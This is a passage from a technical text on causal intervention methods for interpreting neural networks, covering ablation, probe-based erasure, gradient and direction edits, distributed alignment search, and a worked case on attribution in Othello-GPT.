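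Ablating components can also have a large effect on a task even when the components aren't specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they zeroed the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that ranked in the top tenth in at least half of the examples. For most tasks, this hurt performance more than zeroing random components of the same number and type. But zeroing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's set under one way of ranking components, and by 5.4 points more under another. The models therefore needed these components, but mostly not for anything specific to the task. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions. Sets of individual neurons were much more task-specific, though they varied a lot between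 examples.

### Erasing one property by projection

Ablating a complete activation removes everything in it. To remove only one property, we can use a probe to find where the property is. Suppose a linear probe distinguishes past from present tense along a direction $w$ of length 1. Subtracting the activation's component along $w$ gives

$$x' = x_b - (w \cdot x_b)\, w.$$

Now $w \cdot x' = 0$ for every input, so this probe can no longer distinguish the tenses. A newly trained probe may still detect tense along another direction, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a new probe on the edited activations, removes its directions, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

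In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied INLP to the last layer of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. BERT predicted the right word 94 percent of the time before the edit, and they measured how often it still did so afterward. As a control, they removed as many random directions from the 768-dimensional layer as INLP had removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
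|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Syntactic relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes could find where phrases started, but erasing this information didn't hurt the predictions at all. Part of speech clearly mattered, since erasing it did far more damage than erasing random directions. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about syntactic relations, but the evidence there seems weaker because removing 738 of 768 directions ruins the predictions almost regardless of which ones are removed.

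They also checked whether erasing a property had removed other information by giving that property back as an extra input and retraining the final step. Accuracy rose to 97.3 percent for part of speech but reached only 73.8 percent for syntactic relations, so erasing syntactic relations had removed more than intended.

INLP guarantees only that linear probes can't recover the erased property. The model's later layers are nonlinear and may still extract it, so a small effect on predictions after erasure doesn't prove that the model ignores the property.

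### Gradient descent on the activation

Erasure tests whether the model needs a property. To learn how the model uses it, we have to change its value. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, did this by reversing the usual roles in probe training. Normally the activations stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the probe. They kept the trained probe $p$ fixed and adjusted the activation until the probe's output matched a chosen value $v'$. Starting from $x = x_b$, the basic update is

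$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \nabla_x\, \mathcal{L}(p(x), v'),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. Tucker and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, a refinement of this rule, and stopped when the loss had not improved for 5,000 updates. One edit took less than a minute on a desktop graphics card, or under a second on average in batches of 80.

Their test sentences had two possible structures, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling." The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both of them falling, and "was" if the sentence joins two separate statements. One of their probes predicted how far apart any two words were in the sentence's grammatical tree. They edited the activations until this probe's output matched one tree or the other, and then had BERT predict the missing word.

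They wrote 243 sentences of this type. In a large BERT model, edits made with a three-layer distance probe at layers 4 through 21 made plural verbs more likely when they targeted the "were" structure than when they targeted the "was" structure. A probe for each word's depth in the tree was also accurate, but edits based on it had no consistent effect. In a BERT model trained to answer questions, the edits changed the probe's output as intended but barely affected the answers, and the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of target structure.

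Gradient edits resemble adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier give a wrong label. Comparing two valid readings of a sentence is a sensible precaution, because general damage to the activation would not favor the appropriate verb for each reading. A null result is still inconclusive, because the question-answering model may not use syntax, as Tucker and colleagues suggest, or the optimizer may have changed the probe's output without changing what the model uses.

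Li and colleagues applied the same rule to Othello-GPT, with the contents of one square as the property. Since all 64 squares share one activation, changing one can disturb the others. They tried to prevent this by adding the probe's losses on the other squares as a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{edited square}} + \beta \sum_{\text{other squares}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{square}}.$$

Varying $\beta$ between 0 and 0.9 brought no clear improvement.

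### Adding a direction

With a linear probe, there is little left for gradient descent to find. Suppose the probe chooses between an old and a new value using weight vectors $w_{\text{old}}$ and $w_{\text{new}}$, and $q$ is the probability it gives the new one. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = -(1 - q)\,(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}}).$$

Every step therefore moves the activation along the same line, and the only open question is how far to go. We can choose the distance ourselves and make the edit in one step:

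$$x' = x_b + \alpha d.$$

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, edited Othello-GPT in this way and got about as few errors as the gradient method. They took their directions from linear probes that classified each square as mine, yours or empty. Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty had been much less accurate, because the model represents discs relative to the player whose turn it is.

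This edit assumes that the same direction works for every input. It also takes some tuning. If white discs usually have a coordinate of −1 along $d$ and black discs 1, adding $2d$ turns a typical white disc black, but it moves an activation that started at −3 only to −1. If $d$ has length 1, we can avoid this by setting the coordinate to a chosen value $c$:

$$x' = x_b + (c - d \cdot x_b)\, d.$$

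Choosing $c = 0$ gives the projection used for erasure. Choosing $c = d \cdot x_s$ copies the coordinate from a source run.

### Swapping a learned subspace

A probe's direction is whatever best separates the labels, which may not be the direction the model uses. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, instead learns directions by making edits and checking their effects on the output. Let $U$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The swap is

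$$x' = x_b + U U^\top (x_s - x_b).$$

The edited activation matches the source run within the $k$-dimensional subspace and the base run everywhere else. If $k$ equals the full dimension, this is whole-state patching. Geiger and colleagues describe the same operation as rotating both activations, copying $k$ coordinates and rotating back. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accordingly treats DAS as a form of patching in a transformed basis.

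Their two-dimensional example shows why the rotation matters. A network decides whether two inputs $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It computes

$$h_1 = 0.94a - 0.34b, \qquad h_2 = 0.34a + 0.94b,$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. This gives the right answer for all four inputs, but each hidden value mixes $a$ and $b$.

Take the base input $(0, 1)$, whose hidden values are $(-0.34, 0.94)$ and whose output is −1.20, or "false". We want to change $a$ to 1 and leave $b$ alone, which should make the answer "true". The input $a$ affects the hidden values along $u = (0.94, 0.34)$. With the source input $(1, 0)$, the hidden values are $(0.94, 0.34)$. The coordinate along $u$ is 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run, so the swap gives

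$$x' = (-0.34,\ 0.94) + (1 - 0)\,(0.94,\ 0.34) = (0.60,\ 1.28),$$

and the output is $0.60 + 1.28 - 1.8 = 0.08$, or "true". The source input $(1, 1)$ also has $a = 1$ and should work equally well. Only the swap along $u$ gives a positive output with both sources:

| What we copy from the source run | Output, source (1, 0) | Output, source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hidden values | −0.52 | 0.08 |
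| $h_1$ only | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| The coordinate along $u$ | 0.08 | 0.08 |

We could read $u$ off the weights of this network. In a larger one, DAS has to learn $U$, and for that it needs a hypothesis in the form of a small algorithm with a named intermediate value. For a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, let $y^*(b, s)$ be the algorithm's answer when it runs on $b$ but takes the intermediate value from $s$. The training loss is

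$$\mathcal{L}(U) = -\sum_{b,\, s} \log P_U\big(y^*(b, s) \mid b, s\big),$$

where $P_U$ is the network's output probability after the swap. Gradient descent changes only $U$ and leaves the network's weights alone. The usual final score is interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being equal or unequal. The natural algorithm works out whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. DAS found subspaces in the first hidden layer for these two intermediate values, and the best swaps always gave the expected answer. Swapping groups of individual neurons reached at most 73 percent. (These are the best of three training runs, scored on the training data.)

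Their other experiment used a BERT model that judged pairs of sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a representation of whether one word entails the other. A further search split this subspace into separate representations of the two words, with 98 percent accuracy. BERT had apparently stored the two words there, and later layers could work out the relation. So a perfect score shows that the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts, but several kinds of stored content might produce those effects.

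DAS takes more preparation than the other edits. It needs many pairs of inputs with known answers, and the researcher must choose a layer, position and $k$. A full rotation matrix for a 768-dimensional activation has about 590,000 entries, and Geiger and colleagues limited their BERT search to a single token position because of the matrix's size. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search for $k$ with a learned mask that selects how many dimensions to swap. DAS can also exaggerate a representation's role, sometimes by producing states the model would not normally reach.

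### Layer and position

Later layers may undo an edit made at a single layer and position. In one example, Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activation after layer 5 to change the color of a disc. A probe gave the new color after layer 5 but the old color after layer 6. They had edited only the last token position, so earlier positions still contained information about the original board, and attention could bring it back. Suppose a positive coordinate means black and a negative one means white. If an edit moves the coordinate from 1 to −1, and the next layer adds 1.5 based on the unedited positions, the result is 0.5, which means black again.

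Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before Othello-GPT changed its predictions. Besides leftover information, they suggest self-repair as a possible cause, in which later components compensate for a disrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70 percent of the lost effect. At that rate, a component that normally adds 3 to a logit would appear to add only 0.9.

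Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers above. How well the later layers recovered the information depended on whether the word itself was in the input. With the word visible, erasing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points, while erasing it from a higher layer lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. With the word hidden, erasure from the early layers had a larger effect. After erasure from the second layer, later probes reached only 33 to 42 percent accuracy, not far above the 32 percent from guessing the most common class.

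Li and colleagues dealt with overwriting by repeating the edit. They changed the activation after a starting layer, ran the model for one more layer, edited the new activation, and continued to the end. They did this only at the last position, where the model predicts the next move. Starting at the fourth of the eight layers worked best. Earlier activations don't yet represent the board reliably, so the probe's gradient is a poor guide and the edit can damage information that the model uses later to build that representation. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe showed the new board, but the model had too little computation left to work out the new legal moves, so its predictions still fitted the old board.

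A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where an edit will work. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer of an Othello model at a time by computing an activation for which a linear probe would output the desired board. These edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, although the probe was 99.5 percent accurate there. The success of some single-layer edits doesn't contradict the other Othello results, because Hazineh and colleagues measured whether the logits moved toward those for the new board, which can happen even when some predicted moves are wrong.

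A model may also stop representing an intermediate value separately once it has used it. In the equality network, the best DAS score for the two pairwise comparisons fell from 100 percent in the first layer to 67 percent in the second and 53 percent in the third. Guessing would score 50 percent.

We usually have to try a range of layers and positions to find a good one to edit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and moving on to individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Path patching lets an edit reach only one chosen later component, which can show whether one component affects another directly or through a third. Editing several layers in turn, as in the Othello-GPT experiments, can show that the model uses its representation of the board, but it is hard to tell which layer's representation made the difference.

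### Completeness and selectivity

Even at a good layer, an edit may change the target property only partly, or may also change other properties. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT. They used sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy" rather than "keys". They tried to edit the subject's grammatical number without changing the number of the noun nearer the verb.

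To check the edits, they trained separate validation probes on data that the editing methods had not used. These were 99.4 percent accurate for the subject and 88.4 percent for the other noun. Completeness compares the validation probe's output $\hat{P}$ with the intended distribution $P^*$:

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*).$$

For a property with two values, the distance $\delta$ is simply the difference in the probability of either one. If the goal is plural and the probe gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For removal, $P^*$ gives all $k$ values equal probability, and the formula multiplies $\delta$ by $k/(k-1)$ so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. Selectivity compares the output for the other property before and after the edit:

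$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})}{m},$$

where $m$ is the largest change possible from the original distribution. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.5, then $m = 0.8$ and selectivity is $1 - 0.3/0.8 = 0.625$. Reliability is the harmonic mean, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either score is low. In this example it is 0.74.

Canby and colleagues compared six methods. INLP and RLACE erase the property. AlterRep takes the directions found by INLP and pushes the activation to the other side of each probe's boundary. The other three use gradients through a nonlinear probe to edit the activation, with a limit on how far each coordinate may move. The table gives the results in the last layer, with each method at the strength where it was most reliable.

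| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient, one step (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gradient, several attacks combined (AutoAttack) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, 40 steps (PGD) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

With every method, making an edit stronger generally raised completeness but lowered selectivity. The gradient edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, which may mean that BERT represents number less linearly in its earlier layers.

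In every layer, all four methods that set a new value were more complete and more reliable than the two that erased the old one. AlterRep, which sets a value, outperformed INLP, which erases it, even though both used the same probes. Canby and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Changing singular to plural produces something like the activation for "boys", but erasing number produces an activation unlike any the validation probes were trained on, because every subject in an English sentence has number.

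This makes the low scores for erasure hard to interpret, because the measurement may be partly responsible for them. About 70 percent of the subjects in the data were singular. If a probe predicted singular with 70 percent probability after a perfect erasure, completeness would be $1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ instead of 1. Canby and colleagues argue that equal probabilities are still the right target, since the probe should show what the activation contains rather than make the best guess. In any case, the imbalance in the data alone wouldn't lower the score of a perfect erasure to 0.33.

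The more reliable an edit was, the more it usually changed BERT's choice of verb, and AlterRep reversed nearly all of BERT's correct choices. But these edits were to the last layer, just before the output step, so they provide little evidence about how the rest of the model uses grammatical number. The selectivity scores also cover only one other property, so an edit with a score of 0.72 might have changed many things that nobody measured.

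### Choosing an edit

| Question | Suitable edit | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the model carry the difference between two prompts? | Whole-state patching | Two prompts that line up |
| Does the model need this component? | Mean or optimal ablation | Reference inputs |
| Does it need this property at this layer? | Erasure by projection, with random directions as a control | Labels and a linear probe |
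| What would it predict if the property had another value? | Adding a direction, or a gradient edit if linear probes fail | Labels and a probe |
| Does it use an intermediate value as a given algorithm would? | DAS | An algorithm and many input pairs with known answers |

Whole-state patching is usually the best first step because it takes little compute and requires the fewest assumptions. If it has no effect, the place may be irrelevant, or two changes may have canceled out, as they did in the two-dimensional example when the source was $(1, 0)$. Zero ablation is mostly a fallback. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, recommends it when there is no contrasting pair of inputs.

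For a latent saliency map, we need to change one board square at a time and keep the others fixed. It is hard to find a game that differs from the base game in exactly one square, and no legal game produces some of these boards, so we often have no source run to copy from. Ablating the activation would remove the whole board. The remaining option is to use a probe to give one square a new value.

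## Worked case: the squares behind an Othello move

Othello is a good test of this method because we can work out the right answer from the rules. If a move is legal because of three particular squares, editing the model's representation of those squares should make the move less likely, and editing any other square should make no difference. In practice, editing other squares also makes a difference, but more because of how the output is measured than because of the model.

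### The game and the model

Every game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs then change color. A player who cannot do this passes. Since one move can recolor discs several squares away, a list of moves doesn't directly show which color is on a given square.

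Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. It has eight layers, 512-dimensional activations and one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games between people. On unseen games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time for the random-game model and 5.17 percent for the championship model, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain this, because another model, trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

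Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test because it ignores every move the model ranks lower. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability the model gave to all illegal moves in 1,000 games. The total stayed low for most of the game but rose toward the end, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58.

In the random games, every legal move was equally likely. With $K$ legal moves, the best possible prediction therefore gives each a probability of $1/K$ and everything else zero. The random-game model's predictions come close to this, which makes them easy to check but complicates attribution.

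### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues first trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 percent at the best layer of the random-game model and 9.4 percent at the best layer of the championship model. On an untrained network, their error rate was never below 25.4 percent. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 percent everywhere.

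To test whether the random-game model used this board, they edited one disc at a time by gradient descent on the activation, repeating the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last. They prepared two sets of 1,000 edits, one with boards that could arise in a legal game and one with boards that could not. After each edit, they compared the model's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the new board, counting wrong and missing moves.

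| Edited boards | Average errors without an edit | Average errors with an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each wrong move counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 means 60 wrong moves in 1,000 edits. Without an edit, the average is only 2.68 because recoloring one disc usually leaves most legal moves unchanged. The edits still removed about 96 percent of the errors on reachable boards and 98 percent on unreachable ones.

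The unreachable boards provide the stronger evidence. No sequence of moves leads to them, so the model cannot have learned from its training games which moves are legal there. The layers above the edit must have computed the legal moves from the edited board.

### The attribution algorithm

These edits show that the board matters in general. To find out which squares matter for one particular move, Li and colleagues put the same edit inside a loop:

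1. Take the current board $B$ and the legal move $p$ to explain.
2. Run the model without an edit and record the probability of $p$ as $p_0$.
3. For a square $s$, start again from the original activation $x$ and edit the representation of that square, which gives $\tilde{x}$.
4. Let the model finish its computation and record the new probability of $p$ as $p_s$.
5. Assign the square the sensitivity $S_s = p_0 - p_s$, and repeat from step 3 for the next square.

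Each edit starts from the original activation, so each score describes a change to one square, with the others supposedly left alone. The procedure takes one unedited run, one edited run per square, and the gradient steps for each edit.

The starting position is small enough to do by hand. Black discs stand on D4 and E5, white discs on D5 and E4, and black can play C5, D6, E3 or F4. Othello-GPT needs at least one move as input, so imagine an ideal model that gives each of these moves a probability of 0.25. To explain C5, we recolor each disc in turn and apply the rules again:

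| Disc recolored | Legal moves afterward | Probability of C5 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| D5, white to black | E3, F3, F4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| E5, black to white | D6, F4, F6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D4, black to white | C3, C5, E3 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| E4, white to black | C5, C6, D6 | 0.33 | −0.08 |

The two high scores are correct. A black disc on C5 traps the white disc on D5 against the black disc on E5, so the move needs both discs. It also needs C5 to be empty, but the algorithm doesn't specify how to edit an empty square, and the original experiments only changed the colors of discs.

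### Latent saliency maps

A latent saliency map shows these scores as colors on the board. Li and colleagues drew one for the top prediction in each of several positions, after subtracting the board's average score from every square. For the random-game model, the squares that made the move legal scored higher than the others in almost all cases. Someone who knew Othello but not how the model was trained could probably have guessed from these maps that it was predicting legal moves.

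The championship maps were messier. Squares that mattered for legality usually scored high, but so did many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since expert players choose moves for reasons that involve the whole board.

That explanation is reasonable, but the maps can't rule out others. The probes misclassify almost one square in ten in the championship model, and an edit made with a less accurate probe is more likely to disturb other squares. The model's internal representation of the board may also be less reliable. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which the championship model accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. A scattered map could therefore reflect strategy, imprecise edits, or a model that relies partly on the order of moves.

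### Legal moves share the probability

In the worked example, D4 and E4 each scored −0.08 for C5, a move that depends on neither disc. Recoloring either one reduced the number of legal moves from four to three, so each remaining move, including C5, received a larger share of the probability. The negative scores make it look as if the two discs were evidence against C5.

The same thing happens in the other direction. Suppose ten legal moves have a probability of 0.10 each. An edit that makes the chosen move illegal lowers its probability to about zero and scores 0.10. An edit that only makes two other moves legal lowers it to $1/12$, or 0.083, and scores 0.017, although that square has no bearing on whether the chosen move is legal. In general, if there are $K$ legal moves and an edit adds $m$ others, the score is

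$$S = \frac{1}{K} - \frac{1}{K+m} = \frac{m}{K(K+m)}.$$

This is a fraction $m/(K+m)$ of the score for a square the move needs. With $K = 10$ legal moves and $m = 2$ new ones, the fraction is one sixth, which would appear as a faint tint on the map. With two legal moves and two new ones, it is one half, and the irrelevant square would look important.

Subtracting the board's average doesn't help. The four scores in the opening example average 0.083, so after subtraction D5 and E5 have 0.167 while D4 and E4 have −0.167. The irrelevant discs then look as important as the relevant ones, but with the opposite sign.

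The logit difference avoids the problem if the rival is a move that is legal both before and after the edit. As an example, we can give every legal move a logit of 8 and every illegal move a logit of 2. These values are close to those reported for one position in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), where a legal move had a logit of 8.6 and illegal moves had about 2.2.

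| Effect of the edit, starting from ten legal moves | New probability of the chosen move | Drop in probability | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the chosen move illegal | about 0 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Makes two other moves legal | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Makes four other moves illegal | 0.167 | −0.067 | 0 |

New legal moves lower the probability of the chosen move and of its rival by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. The log probability does change, because it includes the shared normalizing term. The plain logit would also work in this idealized case, and Hazineh and colleagues used logit changes for their saliency map of an Othello model. But training doesn't keep the logits of legal moves at 8. A model that lowered all of them by 1 whenever more moves became legal would predict just as well, and attribution by plain logit would again give credit to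 irrelevant squares.

In the opening example, E3 stays legal when we recolor D5 or D4 but not when we recolor E5 or E4, so no single rival works for the whole map. We can instead compare the chosen move's logit with the average logit of all the other moves that are legal on both boards. We could also use a square that stays illegal throughout, such as A1, but training only pushes illegal logits low without making them equal, so they are probably a noisier baseline. Neither comparison works as well for the championship model, where an edit can make a rival move strategically better as well as legal.

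Counting legal moves among the top $K$ is a discrete measure, so it can miss a large effect. In the position from Singh and colleagues, ablating some neurons lowered the legal move's logit from 8.6 to 4.0. If the other legal moves stayed near 8.6, this one became about a hundred times less likely than each of them. It still ranked above every illegal move, so the prediction counted as fully correct.

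### Discs as "mine" and "yours"

Linear probes for black and white did poorly because Othello-GPT represents discs relative to the player about to move. When Nanda and colleagues switched the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", the accuracy of linear probes rose from at most 75.0 percent to 99.6 percent. The best nonlinear probe for black and white had reached 98.7 percent.

The choice of labels affects whether a linear probe can read the board. Let $u$ be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $c$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when $u \cdot c = 1$. If the model stores $u$ along a fixed direction, a linear probe can read it. But black discs have $u = 1$ on black's turns and $u = -1$ on white's turns, so no direction separates black from white, and a weighted sum of $u$ and $c$ can't reproduce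 their product. A network with a hidden layer can compute that product, which is presumably how the nonlinear probes succeeded.

The old linear result looks even weaker in a recent reanalysis. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how well a classifier can do using only simple facts about the input. For Othello, this classifier knew which player had placed each disc but never worked out which discs had changed color. It reached 80 percent accuracy, because many squares are empty or still belong to whoever played there first. Garg treats this as a floor, treats a perfect score as the ceiling, and reports how much of the gap a probe closes:

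$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The linear black/white probe has 74 percent accuracy, so its share is $(0.74 - 0.80)/(1 - 0.80) = -0.30$. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model tracks color changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovers 92 percent.

Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white recovers only 45 percent, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89 percent. The best probe in the original work had an accuracy of 98.3 percent, which by the same formula would correspond to recovering about 90 percent. The difference may well come from how well the two probes were trained. These figures measure what a probe can read, and Garg notes that the method doesn't test whether the model uses that information.

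Nanda and colleagues did test this. They added the direction for the desired state of a square to the residual stream at every layer and counted errors as in the original experiment:

| Edit | Average errors without an edit | Gradient edit | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's color | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simpler edit's success matters for attribution. Gradient descent can make changes that produce the desired probe output but have little to do with how the model stores the board, and adding a direction allows far fewer such changes.

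The model also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc lowered the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. This was less effective than changing "mine" to "yours" directly.

Singh and colleagues looked for a second copy of the board that such edits might miss. After the sixth layer, they removed the two directions that a probe used for a square and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4 percent to 33 percent, no better than guessing among three states, so there seems to be no second linear copy at that layer.

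### Spillover between squares

The attribution algorithm assumes that an edit changes only one square. Baldwin gives a counterexample in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*. Recoloring A1 from white to black should not have affected any legal move in that position. But the probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so the edit also turned B2 black inside the model, and the legal move B4 lost most of its probability.

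A saliency map would give A1 credit for B4 here. A logit difference wouldn't remove the error, because the model did predict as if B4 were illegal. To detect it, one can run the probes for all the squares after each edit and check whether any square other than the edited one has changed. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the overlap was in the model or in the probe, which might have learned that the two squares often have the same color.

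Some overlap is probably unavoidable. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that the 192 directions for 64 squares and three states can be built from shared vectors. Their probe has one vector for each square and one for each state, and combines the two. It reached 99 percent accuracy with little more than half as many parameters as a set of linear probes, and the rows and columns of the board were visible in its square vectors.

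Edits based on this probe, and on ordinary linear probes, produced almost no errors in 1,000 test positions, even when they changed several squares at once. However, Lee and colleagues tried every combination of ten edit strengths for each position. The results show that a suitable strength usually exists, but someone running an attribution has to choose one without knowing which moves should become legal.

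### Late layers and late moves

The Othello results seem to conflict about the end of the game. Hazineh and colleagues found that board edits had little effect late in the game and none in the last two layers. They suggest that the model may rely on "surface statistics" at that stage instead of the board. Yet Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions after move 30 and reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11, or about 6 percent of the original errors, compared with 4 percent for color changes in general.

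Nanda and colleagues added a direction at every layer and checked which moves ranked highest, while Hazineh and colleagues edited a single layer. Hazineh and colleagues took a position with two possible next moves, let the model process one of them, and replaced the resulting activation with one matching the board after the other move. They then measured how similar the model's logits were to those the other move would have produced, averaging over 50 games. An edit can improve this similarity only by as much as the two moves' logits differed to begin with.

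The findings about late layers agree with the original experiments and with other work. Baldwin tested about 28,000 replacements of the whole board and found that they worked best after the fourth and fifth layers, although probes read the board most accurately after the sixth. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) also concludes, from edits at different depths, that the model compresses the moves into a board around its middle layers. Editing every layer succeeds because it includes the middle ones.

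The late game is less clear. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which probes read the whole board correctly with the first layer at which the unembedding gave the right legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the full board, and more often as the game went on. This still happened when the probes had to get only 90 percent of the board right, or only the squares needed to make the moves legal. Late in the game, most empty squares are surrounded by discs and are likely to be legal moves, so the model may have a shortcut that doesn't need the full board.

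A shortcut would fit both sets of results. A single edit in a middle layer would not remove what the shortcut had already added to the residual stream, while repeated edits at every layer could overpower it. If so, the board representation can still control late predictions, but we don't know how much it normally contributes to them. To find out, researchers would need to make the same edit and measure its effect in the same way at every stage of the game. Until then, there is less reason to trust a saliency map from late in a game, especially if it depends on edits at all eight layers.

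Depth also affects whether the model uses its representation of the board. Hazineh and colleagues trained a model with one layer and one attention head, and about 95 percent of its predictions were legal. Linear probes read the board from one-layer models about as accurately as from the first layer of the full model, but editing the representation didn't change the one-layer models' predictions in the intended way. In a model with four layers and one head, the edits worked much as they did in the full model.

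### Models trained on other rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models on mixtures of games from two sets of rules, with 20 million games from each set and no labels to identify the rules. In one variant, only the outermost two trapped discs change color. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs.

Probes trained on standard games could edit the board in a variant nearly as well as probes trained on that variant. This was true even for the game with disappearing discs, where the two sets of probe directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the model uses a shared board for both games.

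The conclusion is plausible, but the edit is a fairly weak test of how closely the boards match. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.67 to the correct one still moves the activation two thirds as far along the correct direction as a perfect match would. Chawla and colleagues applied the edit at all eight layers with a strength they hadn't fully optimized, so an edit along a partly wrong direction could easily have been strong enough.

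When the same list of moves is legal under two sets of rules, the model's prediction depends on which rules it applies as well as on the discs. For standard Othello and the variant with fewer color changes, Chawla and colleagues found that a small group of components around the fourth and fifth layers controls which rules the model applies. They measured the probability the model gave to moves that were legal in only one of the two games. Before any edit, 48 percent of that probability was on standard Othello's moves. Editing the components raised this share to 68 percent or lowered it to 1 percent, depending on the direction of the edit. A map of squares would leave out this effect of the rules, and the attribution algorithm edits only the discs.

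Brodjian and colleagues give a reason not to expect equally clean results elsewhere. They kept the architecture and training the same but simplified the rules in three ways. In one variant, discs never changed color. In another, a player could move to any square next to one of their own discs, but trapped discs still changed color. The third combined both changes. Probes could read the board in every model, but each simplification made the board harder to edit.

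This isn't surprising for the variant that keeps Othello's placement rule but has no color changes. Every game fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's square determines its color and the model doesn't have to represent color separately. The variant with looser placement is more informative. Its legal next moves still depend on the whole board, but a move recolors only 0.27 discs on average, compared with 2.2 in standard Othello. Edits along the probe directions worked much less well. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a model forms an editable board only when the prediction task pushes it to compress the history of moves into one. If so, the edits in standard Othello succeeded partly because of the game's rules.

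### Neurons that detect legal lines

The saliency maps show which squares affect a move but not how the model combines them. Singh and colleagues looked for the combining step in individual neurons. They trained decision trees, each at most four splits deep, to predict each neuron's activation from the state of the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

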